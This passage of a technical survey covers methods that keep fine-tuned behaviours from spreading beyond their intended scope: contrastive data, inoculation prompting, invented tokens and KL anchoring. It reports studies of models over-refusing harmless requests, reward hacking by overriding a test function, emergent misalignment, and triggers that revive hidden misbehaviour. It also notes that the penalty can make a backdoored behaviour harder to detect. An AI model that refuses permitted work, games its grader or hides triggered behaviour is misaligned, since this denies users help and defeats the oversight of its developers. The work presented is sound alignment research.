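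### Refusals as a test case

Refusing harmful requests is the most studied rule with a limited scope. Just outside its scope are harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer process. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse these too, which researchers call over-refusal.

The first widely used test, XSTest, has 250 handwritten harmless prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts written by a language model. Neither includes answers to train on. By 2025 both had become fairly easy. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fixed group of models had average refusal rates of 12.1% on XSTest and 6.2% on OR-Bench.

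They then built a harder set that could also serve as training data, with 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 test prompts in 44 categories of risk. One language model wrote requests that were meant to seem harmful but be harmless, and a second judged whether each was really unsafe. Several other models then tried to answer each request, which stayed in the set only if at least one refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. People also checked the test prompts. The same fixed group of models refused 40.5% of the new prompts.

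Zhang and colleagues tested the data by training models with no prior instruction or safety training. They trained some on 12,000 general examples and others on those examples plus 1,300 of the new ones. The table shows how often the models refused harmless requests outright, on the new test set and on a hard subset of OR-Bench. The last column comes from Sorry-Bench, the set of harmful requests on which these models did worst.

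| Model and training data | Refused, new test set | Refused, hard OR-Bench | Handled harmful requests safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 34.5% | 46.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general and new | 0.8% | 22.5% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, general | 42.6% | 55.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, general and new | 1.2% | 35.3% | 95.6% |

On the other three sets of harmful requests, both models scored 99% or more with and without the new data. So wrongful refusals fell sharply and safety did not suffer. But refusals almost disappeared only on prompts made the same way as the training data. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, about half of Qwen's refusals and almost two thirds of Llama's remained. A test on held-out examples from familiar categories would miss this kind of gap.

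The scoring also inflates the result, because an answer that gives safe information and avoids the harmful part counts as a success for both harmless and harmful requests. A model that answered everything this way would score 100% on both even if it couldn't tell them apart. The training answers took this form, each describing a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, answering the safe one and warning about the other. The trained models may therefore have learned a cautious style of answering as much as a better boundary between harmless and harmful requests. For a developer who wants harmless questions answered as before, an unnecessary warning is a milder kind of spillover.

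Zhang and colleagues' method of selecting prompts is useful for other rules. A developer can train a first version of the model, run it on many near-scope prompts, and add those on which it wrongly applied the rule, since these are the most useful examples for training. But this method also selects prompts that are in scope and were mislabelled as out of scope. Suppose 5% of the candidate prompts are really in scope, and the first version applies the rule to 95% of those and to 20% of the rest. Then 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.19), or 20%, of the selected prompts will be mislabelled. Someone should therefore check every selected prompt against the written scope test before using it.

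### Explaining the reason for a rule

People often use the reason for a rule to work out where it stops. If the boss's email program shows emojis as empty boxes, the rule should cover emails on which she is copied but not chat messages. If she finds emojis unprofessional, it should probably cover chat messages too. A model that had learned the reason might likewise need fewer examples of where the rule stops.

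Before fine-tuning a model on examples, Li, Wichers and colleagues trained it on documents that described the behaviour they wanted (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026). According to Hahm and colleagues' summary, this can help the model generalize from the later examples as intended.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how far such documents can settle what the examples leave open. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter whose rules for sharing out the work never mention price. Another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They trained each model on one set, taught it to follow instructions, and then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the correct one under the charter.

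The examples fitted both rules, just as emails to the boss fit both a narrow and a broad rule about emojis. The documents determined which rule the model followed. When the charter and the price later pointed to different crews, the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of cases after reading about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew in 92% after reading about price.

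The researchers undid most of this by replacing 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the charter and the price disagreed and the clerk went against the documents. The model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter then followed it in only 13% of cases. The model trained on price chose the cheapest crew in 46%, down from 92%. A small number of contrastive pairs that separate two readings of a rule can therefore outweigh thousands of examples that fit both, but a small number of mislabelled pairs could also do serious damage.

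Asking the model about the rule would not have revealed the change. The model now mostly chose the cheapest crew, but in conversation it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Descriptions were also a weak substitute for examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the other two appeared only in the documents. The documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of these clauses with general descriptions. In a second invented setting, a variant of Python, models followed the rules missing from the fine-tuning examples less often as fine-tuning went on.

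The training method mattered too. On a different Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by about 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 after reinforcement learning. Some models that reasoned before answering quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Most of these results come from single training runs in one simple setting, and AI companies may have better training methods. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) also found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

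Documents can also teach a model unintended links between traits, as Hahm and colleagues found in October 2026 with Ducky, the rubber duck that discouraged friendships. After the document training, a system prompt that asked only for a character's first trait produced the second in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the character, even without fine-tuning on the first trait. Training the model beforehand to avoid the second trait prevented this, but only because the researchers already knew which trait to look for.

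These documents were unusually direct. The instructions for writing them presented one character's fondness for owls and acacia trees as signs of the same identity, and described ordinary assistants as having neither fondness. An explanation of an emoji rule would rarely go that far, but a document that justifies the rule by portraying a formal, deferential assistant could tie the missing emojis to a stiff tone everywhere. It is safer to describe the reason and the situations it covers without inventing a character. The documents should also state what the model does outside the scope, for instance that emails to teammates keep their usual tone. Baines and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn facts imperfectly from documents containing negations, so "the rule does not apply to teammates" may be poor wording.

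Training on documents may be worth trying for a long set of principles that no collection of examples could cover. For a single rule, the person writing the pairs can use the reason for the rule to decide cases such as the copied email, and include those cases in the data. This takes perhaps a few hundred examples, while the charter experiment used 190 million tokens of documents.

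## Using the training prompt to confine a behaviour

Sometimes a developer can't write clean pairs of examples, because the only good source of data shows a wanted and an unwanted behaviour in the same answers. Suppose a manager wants a model to learn from 5,000 emails from her staff. The emails contain no emojis, as she wants, but nearly all flatter her. Removing the flattering ones would leave little to train on, and rewriting them all would be expensive.

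Inoculation prompting leaves the training answers unchanged but starts each prompt with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You flatter the reader." The developer removes the instruction when the model is deployed, and most of the flattery should disappear with it. Two teams introduced the method independently in October 2025. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has since used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

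### How inoculation works

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took short maths problems and rewrote every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when answering general questions. They then put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and tested the model without that sentence. It answered in English, but still often in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and used almost no capitals.

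The supervised loss suggests why this works. With an inoculation prompt c, it becomes

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the original model starts an answer in Spanish with probability 0.1% without the prompt and 99% with it. The loss on that choice is 6.9 without the prompt and 0.01 with it. Training raises the model's score for Spanish in proportion to one minus the probability, so the prompt makes the increase about 100 times smaller. The prompt doesn't make capitals any more likely, so the model still learns to write in them.

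Tan and colleagues support this explanation with a two-stage experiment. They first trained a small Qwen model to write in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

The method also limited emergent misalignment. Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, and even on unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case.

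In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programming answers that cheat. One problem is to write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, with 10 as the test case, and the training answer always returns 2. The inoculation prompts were instructions to write code that passes only the given test. When tested without these prompts, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without inoculation. When trained with two of the four prompts, it even solved more problems than before training, although every training answer was a cheat. Inoculation also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

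The prompt's wording matters, though. One prompt against flattery began "Behave as if", and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the original model. In four comparisons, the correlation between how strongly a prompt produced the behaviour and how well it worked as an inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Simple prompts may not be enough for subtler data. A January 2026 post, *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, describes a set of realistic cheating examples for which the only prompt that worked was based heavily on the one used to generate the data.

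Part of the apparent success may also come from the model tying what it learns to the training prompt, including the wanted behaviour. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, found that any fixed training prompt can have this effect, so dropping the prompt weakens both the wanted and unwanted behaviours. Rephrasing the prompt from example to example reduced the effect. This effect can't explain all of the benefit, because unrelated instructions worked much worse than inoculation prompts in Wichers and colleagues' tests.

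### Where the behaviour comes back

Standard inoculation puts the same prompt on every training example, so the data contain no examples of the unwanted behaviour staying off under other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that many seemingly unrelated prompts triggered the behaviour again. After inoculated training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

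In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, for example naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with about 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format, and the tests used the same format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers. The researchers then trained it with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this nearly eliminated the behaviour when there was no system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the training prompt was restored.

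Similar prompts also brought the behaviour back. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", the share of answers in which the trained models called themselves Hitler ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the model. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", produced substantial rates. With a second inoculation prompt, about a well-known person from the 20th century, the behaviour returned only under very similar wording, so it is hard to predict from one experiment how much a behaviour will return under other prompts.

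Training a model on its own answers can help confine a behaviour to the training prompt. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained this way gave no misaligned answers under similar or opposite prompts. Under the exact training prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. However, this method made little difference for Qwen3-32B. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced the behaviour's spread to other prompts but did not eliminate it.

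Other remedies leave hidden triggers as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Kaczér and colleagues measured low rates of misalignment after adding harmless examples, but their models may likewise still be misaligned in contexts resembling the training data.

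An invented word could help confine a behaviour, since ordinary prompts shouldn't resemble it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave only in the context marked by this token, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. When the token was absent, the model gave risky advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. But ordinary inoculation did better, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in training also brought back some of the misalignment, even without the token.

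### Stratified inoculation prompting

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, addressed the missing boundary by adding contrast to the prompts. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small number of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In one of their setups, a model should learn to use technical financial terms from answers that also give reckless advice. Asked what to do with $5,000 of emergency savings, a typical training answer recommends leveraged funds, while its clean version recommends an insured savings account. With about 5,000 training examples, the method works as follows:

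1. Select the examples that are almost certainly clean. In the main experiments these were 5% of the total, or 250.
2. Repeat them until they fill 25% of the training positions, so that the model sees each one about five times. The total length of training stays the same.
3. Give these repetitions varied system prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour. A quarter are neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and a quarter are irrelevant statements, such as one about how long honey keeps. Another quarter ask for the opposite behaviour, for instance careful financial guidance. The rest quote the inoculation prompt and tell the model not to follow it.
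4. Put the inoculation prompt, here "You give reckless financial advice", on all the other examples.
5. Remove all these added prompts when the model goes into use.

The prompts that ask for the opposite correspond to near-scope examples, since they mention the unwanted behaviour's subject but their answers don't show the behaviour. Removing either these prompts or the direct refusals from the mix increased leakage (here, the unwanted behaviour appearing under prompts that don't request it). Removing either of the other two kinds made no clear difference.

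Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six combinations of behaviours on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Leakage in the table is an average over six kinds of prompt, including no system prompt, negated requests and prompts that share words with the inoculation prompt. All scores run from 0 to 100. The "clean data" column comes from models trained only on clean examples, 20 times as many as the other methods had.

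| Wanted and unwanted behaviour | Leakage, standard inoculation | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, clean data | Wanted behaviour, standard | Wanted behaviour, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself; flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| French; all capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Stating its confidence; poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Historical background; dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
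| Technical terms; harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Advice for different outcomes; dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Average leakage fell from 52.9 to 22.4, compared with 15.8 for the models trained on clean data. Stratified inoculation worked least well in the financial setup, where the models still gave harmful advice far more often than those trained on clean data. This was also the only setup in which the wanted behaviour was less common than under standard inoculation.

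A separate experiment measured how the prompts and the repetition each contributed to the improvement. Without repetition, replacing the inoculation prompt on the clean examples with a single neutral prompt reduced average leakage from 53.2 to 43.1, and using varied prompts instead reduced it to 34.8. Repeating the clean examples accounts for most of the remaining fall to 22.4. Repetition also helped when those examples kept the inoculation prompt (oversampled inoculation), but less than with varied prompts. Since oversampled and stratified inoculation used the same examples equally often, the difference must come from the prompts.

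Stratified inoculation also limited harm outside the trained subject. In the three setups with harmful advice, an average of 8.4% of answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 22.9% after standard inoculation and 56.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. These rates count only coherent answers, and fewer than 40% of the financial model's answers were coherent after stratified inoculation.

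A simpler alternative is to discard the mixed examples and repeat the 250 clean ones about 20 times. This led to less leakage than stratified inoculation, but the wanted behaviour was somewhat weaker, scoring 0.91 against 0.97 for stratified inoculation on a scale where 1 is the result of training on the full set of clean data. It also damaged the financial model, and 287 of that model's 600 answers were too garbled or doubtful to score. Someone who already has a few hundred clean examples could try this first and check the quality of the answers before using a more complicated method.

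### Mistakes in choosing clean examples

Dymkiewicz and colleagues had clean and mixed versions of every answer, so they knew which were which. A developer with real data would need a classifier or human reviewers to tell them apart, and mislabelling one kind of answer matters much more than mislabelling the other. The next table shows average leakage after the researchers deliberately mislabelled part of each group.

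| Share of the group mislabelled | Bad examples marked clean | Clean examples marked bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

A bad example marked clean teaches the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts, and repeating the example multiplies its effect. At a 5% error rate, the error affected about 60 of 5,000 training positions, yet leakage rose by a third. At 50%, leakage was higher than with standard inoculation. A clean example marked bad just receives an inoculation prompt it doesn't need, and even 1,875 such positions did not increase average leakage.

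A developer should therefore treat an example as clean only when there is little doubt, and inoculate the rest. This is hard when clean examples are rare. Suppose 250 of 5,000 examples are clean, and a classifier passes 90% of them and 1% of the bad ones. It will pass 225 clean examples and about 48 bad ones, so more than 17% of the examples it passes will be bad. The errors in the experiment were random, but real classifiers may also miss the same subtle cases repeatedly.

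### When someone asks for the behaviour

An objection to inoculation is that it trains a model to misbehave on request. This hardly matters for some behaviours. The manager in the earlier example loses nothing if her model can flatter someone when she asks, and the original model could probably do so anyway. It matters more for dangerous medical advice, because a user could get it by typing the inoculation prompt.

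Dymkiewicz and colleagues accept that their method leaves this trigger in place, and they suggest weakening it by dilution, which replaces some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share of bad answers replaced. The wanted behaviour stayed strong, and average leakage under other prompts did not rise. In an earlier post on the work, they also describe giving clean answers to rephrased versions of the inoculation prompt. This sharply reduced the unwanted behaviour under new requests for it, but not under the exact prompt.

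Dilution only partly solves the problem, since a dangerous behaviour is still dangerous when reduced by half. It also trains the model to disobey its system prompt in some examples. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, worried that this kind of training could make a model less obedient to system prompts in general. Dymkiewicz and colleagues report general instruction-following tests for stratified inoculation without dilution, so their results don't show whether dilution has this effect.

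Africa and Holmes got a better result in November 2026 by replacing the inoculation prompt with a new token that users can't type. With the model's weights fixed, they first trained the token's numerical representation on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted behaviour. One task was to pick which of two answers showed more of what the token stood for. They then fine-tuned three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters with the token as the entire inoculation prompt, alongside clean examples under varied prompts. Finally, they deleted the token from the deployed model.

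In the informative comparisons on the main tasks, typing the English inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, but at most 8% of the time with the deleted token. For sports advice on the Qwen model, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%. The researchers also tried 21 typed prompts, including the English inoculation prompt and its translations, and none brought back much of the dangerous sports or financial advice.

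An arbitrary new token was not enough to confine the behaviour. When Africa and Holmes skipped the first stage of training, typing the letter "z" could bring the behaviour back on Qwen. Putting an English sentence around the token was also a problem, because the model tied the behaviour to the sentence. That may partly explain why O'Brien and colleagues got a weaker result, since their training prompts described the special context in ordinary language.

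The behaviour is still in the model and returned when the researchers restored the token. An attacker with access to the weights could also search for strings that trigger it, which worked on two of the three models. Without any trigger, the deleted token kept leakage about as low as stratified inoculation did on most tasks, but not all. After training on answers that agreed with users' maths solutions, Qwen accepted wrong solutions 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 27.4% with the deleted token and 17.7% with stratified inoculation.

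## Penalising change on out-of-scope inputs

Contrastive pairs and inoculation prompts both change the training data. A developer who controls the training loss can also add a term that grows as the model's answers to out-of-scope prompts diverge from the original model's. This divergence penalty doesn't need correct answers for those prompts, because the original model supplies the targets. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, it cut the leakage of one update from 21.8% to 1.6% and left the trained rule intact. Similar penalties on badly chosen prompts either barely reduced leakage or stopped the model from learning the rule.

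### The loss

The general form is

L = L_task + λ · average over x in A of KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) )

As before, π₀ is the original model and π is the model in training. L_task is the loss that teaches the rule, such as the supervised fine-tuning or DPO loss. A is the set of anchor prompts, on which the penalty compares π with π₀, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

In Usama and Qadir's main experiments, each training step used 16 examples of the rule and 16 anchor prompts. The penalty compared the next-token probabilities of the original model and the model being trained on the anchor prompts. With LoRA, switching off the adapter gives the original model's probabilities, so only full fine-tuning needs a second copy of the model in memory. For a model of seven or eight billion weights, full fine-tuning took about two and a half minutes without anchor prompts, about seven with 16 per step, and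 about 22 with 64.

The penalty is zero at the start, when the two models are identical. As they diverge, it pushes each option's score back in proportion to the change in that option's probability. If the original model ends an email to the sister with an emoji 90% of the time and the trained model does so 80% of the time, the push has strength 0.1λ. If the trained model's rate drops to 10%, the strength is 0.8λ.

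### How far the probabilities must move to change a decision

Usama and Qadir proved a simple condition that connects KL divergence to leakage. Suppose a model chooses the most probable of several options, and let g be the gap between the original model's top two probabilities. Training can change the decision only if

KL(π₀ ‖ π) ≥ g² / 2

The proof takes three steps:

1. Before another option can overtake the original choice, the probability lost by the original choice and the probability gained by the other option must add up to at least g.
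2. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of all the absolute changes in probability, so it must be at least g/2.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Twice (g/2)² is g²/2.

If the original model gives its top two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the gap is 0.3 and the divergence must reach at least 0.045 nats before the top choice can change. This bound is fairly tight. If a third option has the remaining 0.1, the smallest change that produces a tie gives the top two 0.45 each, a divergence of 0.051 nats. When the top two probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the choice can change at a divergence of 0.0008 nats, but when they are 0.95 and 0.03, it takes at least 0.42.

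A large divergence doesn't always change a decision. If training moves the three probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the divergence is 0.31 nats, but the model makes the same choice with more confidence.

Usama and Qadir compared leakage with average KL divergence on out-of-scope questions in 256 trained variants of six models. These included variants trained with supervised, preference and reinforcement learning, with and without safeguards. The Spearman correlation was 0.94, where 1 means that both measures rank the variants in the same order. Some correlation is inevitable, since both measure change on the same questions. The result is still useful because training can reduce KL divergence directly, whereas a count of changed decisions provides no gradient.

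Average divergence predicts leakage less precisely when leakage is low. Variants with an average divergence between 0.01 and 0.03 nats had leakage of 1.4% to 5.2%, because the same average causes more leakage when the divergence falls on close decisions. The share of questions on which the divergence exceeds g²/2 accounts for this. Among variants with less than 6% leakage, this share had a correlation of 0.89 with leakage, compared with 0.74 for the average.

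A developer can calculate this share on the anchor prompts as soon as training ends. It was below 10% for 99 of the variants, and 93 of those leaked less than 5% on new questions, so it is a quick way to discard bad candidates before a proper test.

### Why the choice of prompts matters

Penalising change on the training prompts works against the rule where it should apply. This is why the KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested cut the trained behaviour nearly in half while preventing its spread. With such a penalty, the model's out-of-scope behaviour also depends on how the restrained update generalises.

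Usama and Qadir compared several safeguards on their medical and relabelling updates. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The medical gain is the rise in accuracy on medical questions, and the relabelling gain is the rise in the share of science and technology articles that the model labels "Business". Both are in percentage points.

| Safeguard | Leakage, medical | Medical gain | Leakage, relabelling | Relabelling gain |
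|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 2.2 | 21.8% | 82.7 |
| Penalty on the size of the weight change | 6.7% | 3.5 | 10.8% | 81.5 |
| Replay of 1,000 original decisions | 6.5% | 2.3 | 6.6% | 83.9 |
| KL on generic chat | 8.4% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 83.9 |
| KL on training prompts, λ = 1 | 5.3% | 2.1 | about 4.5% | 80.3 |
| KL on training prompts, λ = 10 | 2.2% | 1.1 | 1.4% | 2.4 |
| KL on out-of-scope questions, λ = 1 | 3.3% | 2.2 | 1.6% | 84.3 |
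| KL on out-of-scope questions, λ = 10 | 1.4% | 2.0 | 1.1% | 82.3 |

The penalty on training prompts was weighted more heavily where the original model had answered correctly. With λ = 10, it reduced leakage to 1.4% for the relabelling update, but the model no longer learned the relabelling. Applying the penalty to out-of-scope questions instead, with the same λ, gave slightly lower leakage, and the model still learned almost the whole rule. The two penalties differed less for the medical update, where a moderate penalty on training prompts was a reasonable second choice.

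Penalising the size of the weight change had a limited effect because it doesn't distinguish between a change that affects only news questions and one that affects everything. Replay, which adds the original model's answers to the training data, worked better. The KL penalty covered the right model behaviour, but it was applied to chat text, which was the wrong format. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the relabelling update's leakage only from 30.5% to 30.0%.

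In Usama and Qadir's experiments, adding a separate penalty on out-of-scope questions reduced leakage more than strengthening the KL penalty that reinforcement learning usually applies to the training prompts. With the separate penalty and the usual KL weight of 0.04, all four runs kept the rule and leaked between 1.2% and 2.0%. The stronger KL penalty raised the weight to 1, without the separate penalty. In one set of these runs, leakage from the relabelling update fell to 2.1% on Qwen and 8.3% on Llama, but the relabelling gain fell by almost half. In a second set with a different random seed, the models kept the rule, but Qwen leaked 6.8% and Llama 24.4%.

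### What anchoring achieved

Usama and Qadir call the penalty on out-of-scope questions "anchoring". With λ = 1, it reduced the relabelling update's leakage on Llama from 30.5% to 2.7%. For the legal update, leakage fell from 9.5% to 2.2% on Qwen and from 15.6% to 3.1% on Llama.

The relabelling figures overstate the penalty's benefit for a well-designed rule, because part of the original leakage came from the unintended preference for option C. With shuffled options, anchoring reduced leakage from 7.9% to 1.8% on Qwen and from 11.4% to 2.8% on Llama. This fourfold reduction is the fairer estimate. The relabelling gain was still more than 83 points.

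A small improvement is harder to preserve under anchoring than a clear rule. On a larger test of 6,277 medical questions, anchoring reduced Qwen's accuracy gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2, although the medical gain looks unchanged in the table above. Llama gained only about 0.9 points with ordinary training and 1.2 to 1.5 with anchoring. Anchoring also removes improvements outside the scope that a developer may want to keep, such as Qwen's small gain in other subjects after medical training.

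Anchoring worked with other kinds of training and with larger models. On Qwen, it cut leakage from relabelling with DPO from 34.1% to 1.4%. On the 72-billion-weight Qwen model, it cut the relabelling update's leakage from 13.8–15.1% to 1.5–1.7%. It worked less well on Mistral-7B, where leakage was 10.9% for the medical update and 9.5% for relabelling, although a lower learning rate helped.

Anchoring also reduced the changes that accumulate over several updates. Usama and Qadir trained the medical, legal, relabelling and fact-editing updates one after another, then compared the final models with the originals on questions outside all four scopes. Qwen's decisions differed on 19.0% of these questions without anchoring and 4.3% with it. For Llama, the figures were 41.1% and 5.8%.

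### Choosing anchor prompts

The format of the anchor prompts matters more than their subject. When Usama and Qadir replaced their anchors with multiple-choice questions from two datasets that were not in the test, leakage stayed low across the medical and relabelling updates, at 1.8% to 6.7%, compared with 1.6% to 5.2% for the original anchors. Subject still made some difference for the medical update. Llama changed 10.1% of its answers to general-knowledge questions when the anchors left out such questions, compared with 6.4% when the anchors included them. Raising λ to 10 reduced that figure to 5.5%.

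In a separate experiment, protecting answers in one format did little to protect answers in another. Usama and Qadir used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to solve maths problems, then asked it unrelated factual questions that needed short written answers. The table shows how many of those answers changed in substance.

| Anchor prompts | Factual answers changed | Gain in maths accuracy (points) |
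|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 8.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 29.4% | 8.8 |
| Multiple-choice and written-answer questions | 12.3% | 9.1 |

Running the unchanged model with a different batch size altered 5.9% of the answers, so 12.3% is not far above what noise alone produces. The anchors for the emoji rule should therefore be requests for emails and chat messages, because multiple-choice questions would do little to keep emojis in an email to the sister.

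The benefit is less clear for long replies. On ordinary chat requests, the medical, legal and relabelling updates changed the substance of 40% to 51% of replies without anchoring, and 23% to 36% with multiple-choice anchors. But changing only the batch size altered 21% of Qwen's replies and 11% of Llama's, according to the language model that judged them.

A random sample of past requests may also contain too few near-scope prompts. This problem is clearest in the fact-editing update. With 400 true facts in the training data, anchoring lowered Qwen's overall leakage from 12.1% to 2.8%, but its leakage on near-scope questions fell only from 30.3% to 29.8%. Near-scope questions made up 3.6% of the traffic, so a random batch of 16 anchor prompts would contain one in only about half of the steps.

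A developer should therefore include near-scope prompts far more often than they occur in real use. For the emoji rule, half of the anchors could come from requests such as emails to teammates and chat messages to the boss. As with C3PO, their weight should not be too high.

Removing every in-scope prompt from the anchors seems less important. When Usama and Qadir drew anchors from all the traffic, including in-scope questions, leakage and the intended change were both practically the same. In-scope questions made up only 9% to 18% of that traffic, and the task loss was evidently strong enough to outweigh the penalty on them. A company whose rule applies to a small share of requests can probably use its past requests as anchors without sorting them perfectly. This would not work for a rule that covers most of what the model does, because the penalty would then resemble one on the training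 prompts.

### Anchoring the model without a system prompt

When a rule should apply only under a particular system prompt, the anchors can be ordinary requests without that prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* calls this persona-preserving regularization. Its researchers had found that behaviours often spread by changing the model's default character, so they penalised changes to how the model answers when it has no system prompt:

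L = L_task(under the training prompt) + average over x of KL( π₀(·|no system prompt, x) ‖ π(·|no system prompt, x) )

They trained two behaviours, mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Both had previously spread widely when trained under this prompt. They also tried replay, using answers that the original model gave without a system prompt. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared under the training prompt and, on average, under more than a dozen other prompts.

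| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Training prompt, KL | Other prompts, no penalty | Other prompts, KL | Other prompts, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating | 69.0% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 64.0% | 50.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

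The penalty covered only the case without a system prompt, yet the behaviours also became much rarer under prompts that asked the model to be a detective, a merchant or an angel. This fits the idea that a shared default character carries behaviour from one prompt to another. A simpler explanation is that, because "You are a helpful assistant" hardly changes how a model behaves, the model could satisfy both parts of the loss only by tying goblins to that exact sentence, which the other prompts didn't contain. Either way, the experiment shows that a model can learn a fine distinction between contexts when the loss requires one.

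The same precision could help someone hide a behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice, with a trigger such as a code or a future date in the system prompt. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 28% to 49% of the time even when the trigger was absent, which would make the problem easy to notice. The penalty reduced that rate to 2% to 5%, but the rate when the trigger was present stayed at around 60%. Low spillover is therefore not evidence that the trained behaviour is harmless.

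### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

The researchers also used the penalty against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that called a function named "run_tests". The model could define this function itself, and an empty version that never reported an error earned as much as a correct solution. They trained the model with a prompt describing an expert Python programmer and again applied the penalty to answers without a system prompt.

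They compared this with a standard KL penalty on the training prompts and with inoculation, in which the training prompt described the loophole and encouraged the model to use it. The table shows the average accuracy over four test prompts, including one that told the model not to hack, and the range of hacking rates across them.

| Training | Average accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
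| Standard reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| With KL on the training prompts | 40.3% | 0% |
| With inoculation | 39.1% | 23.3–45.1% |
| With KL on answers without a system prompt | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

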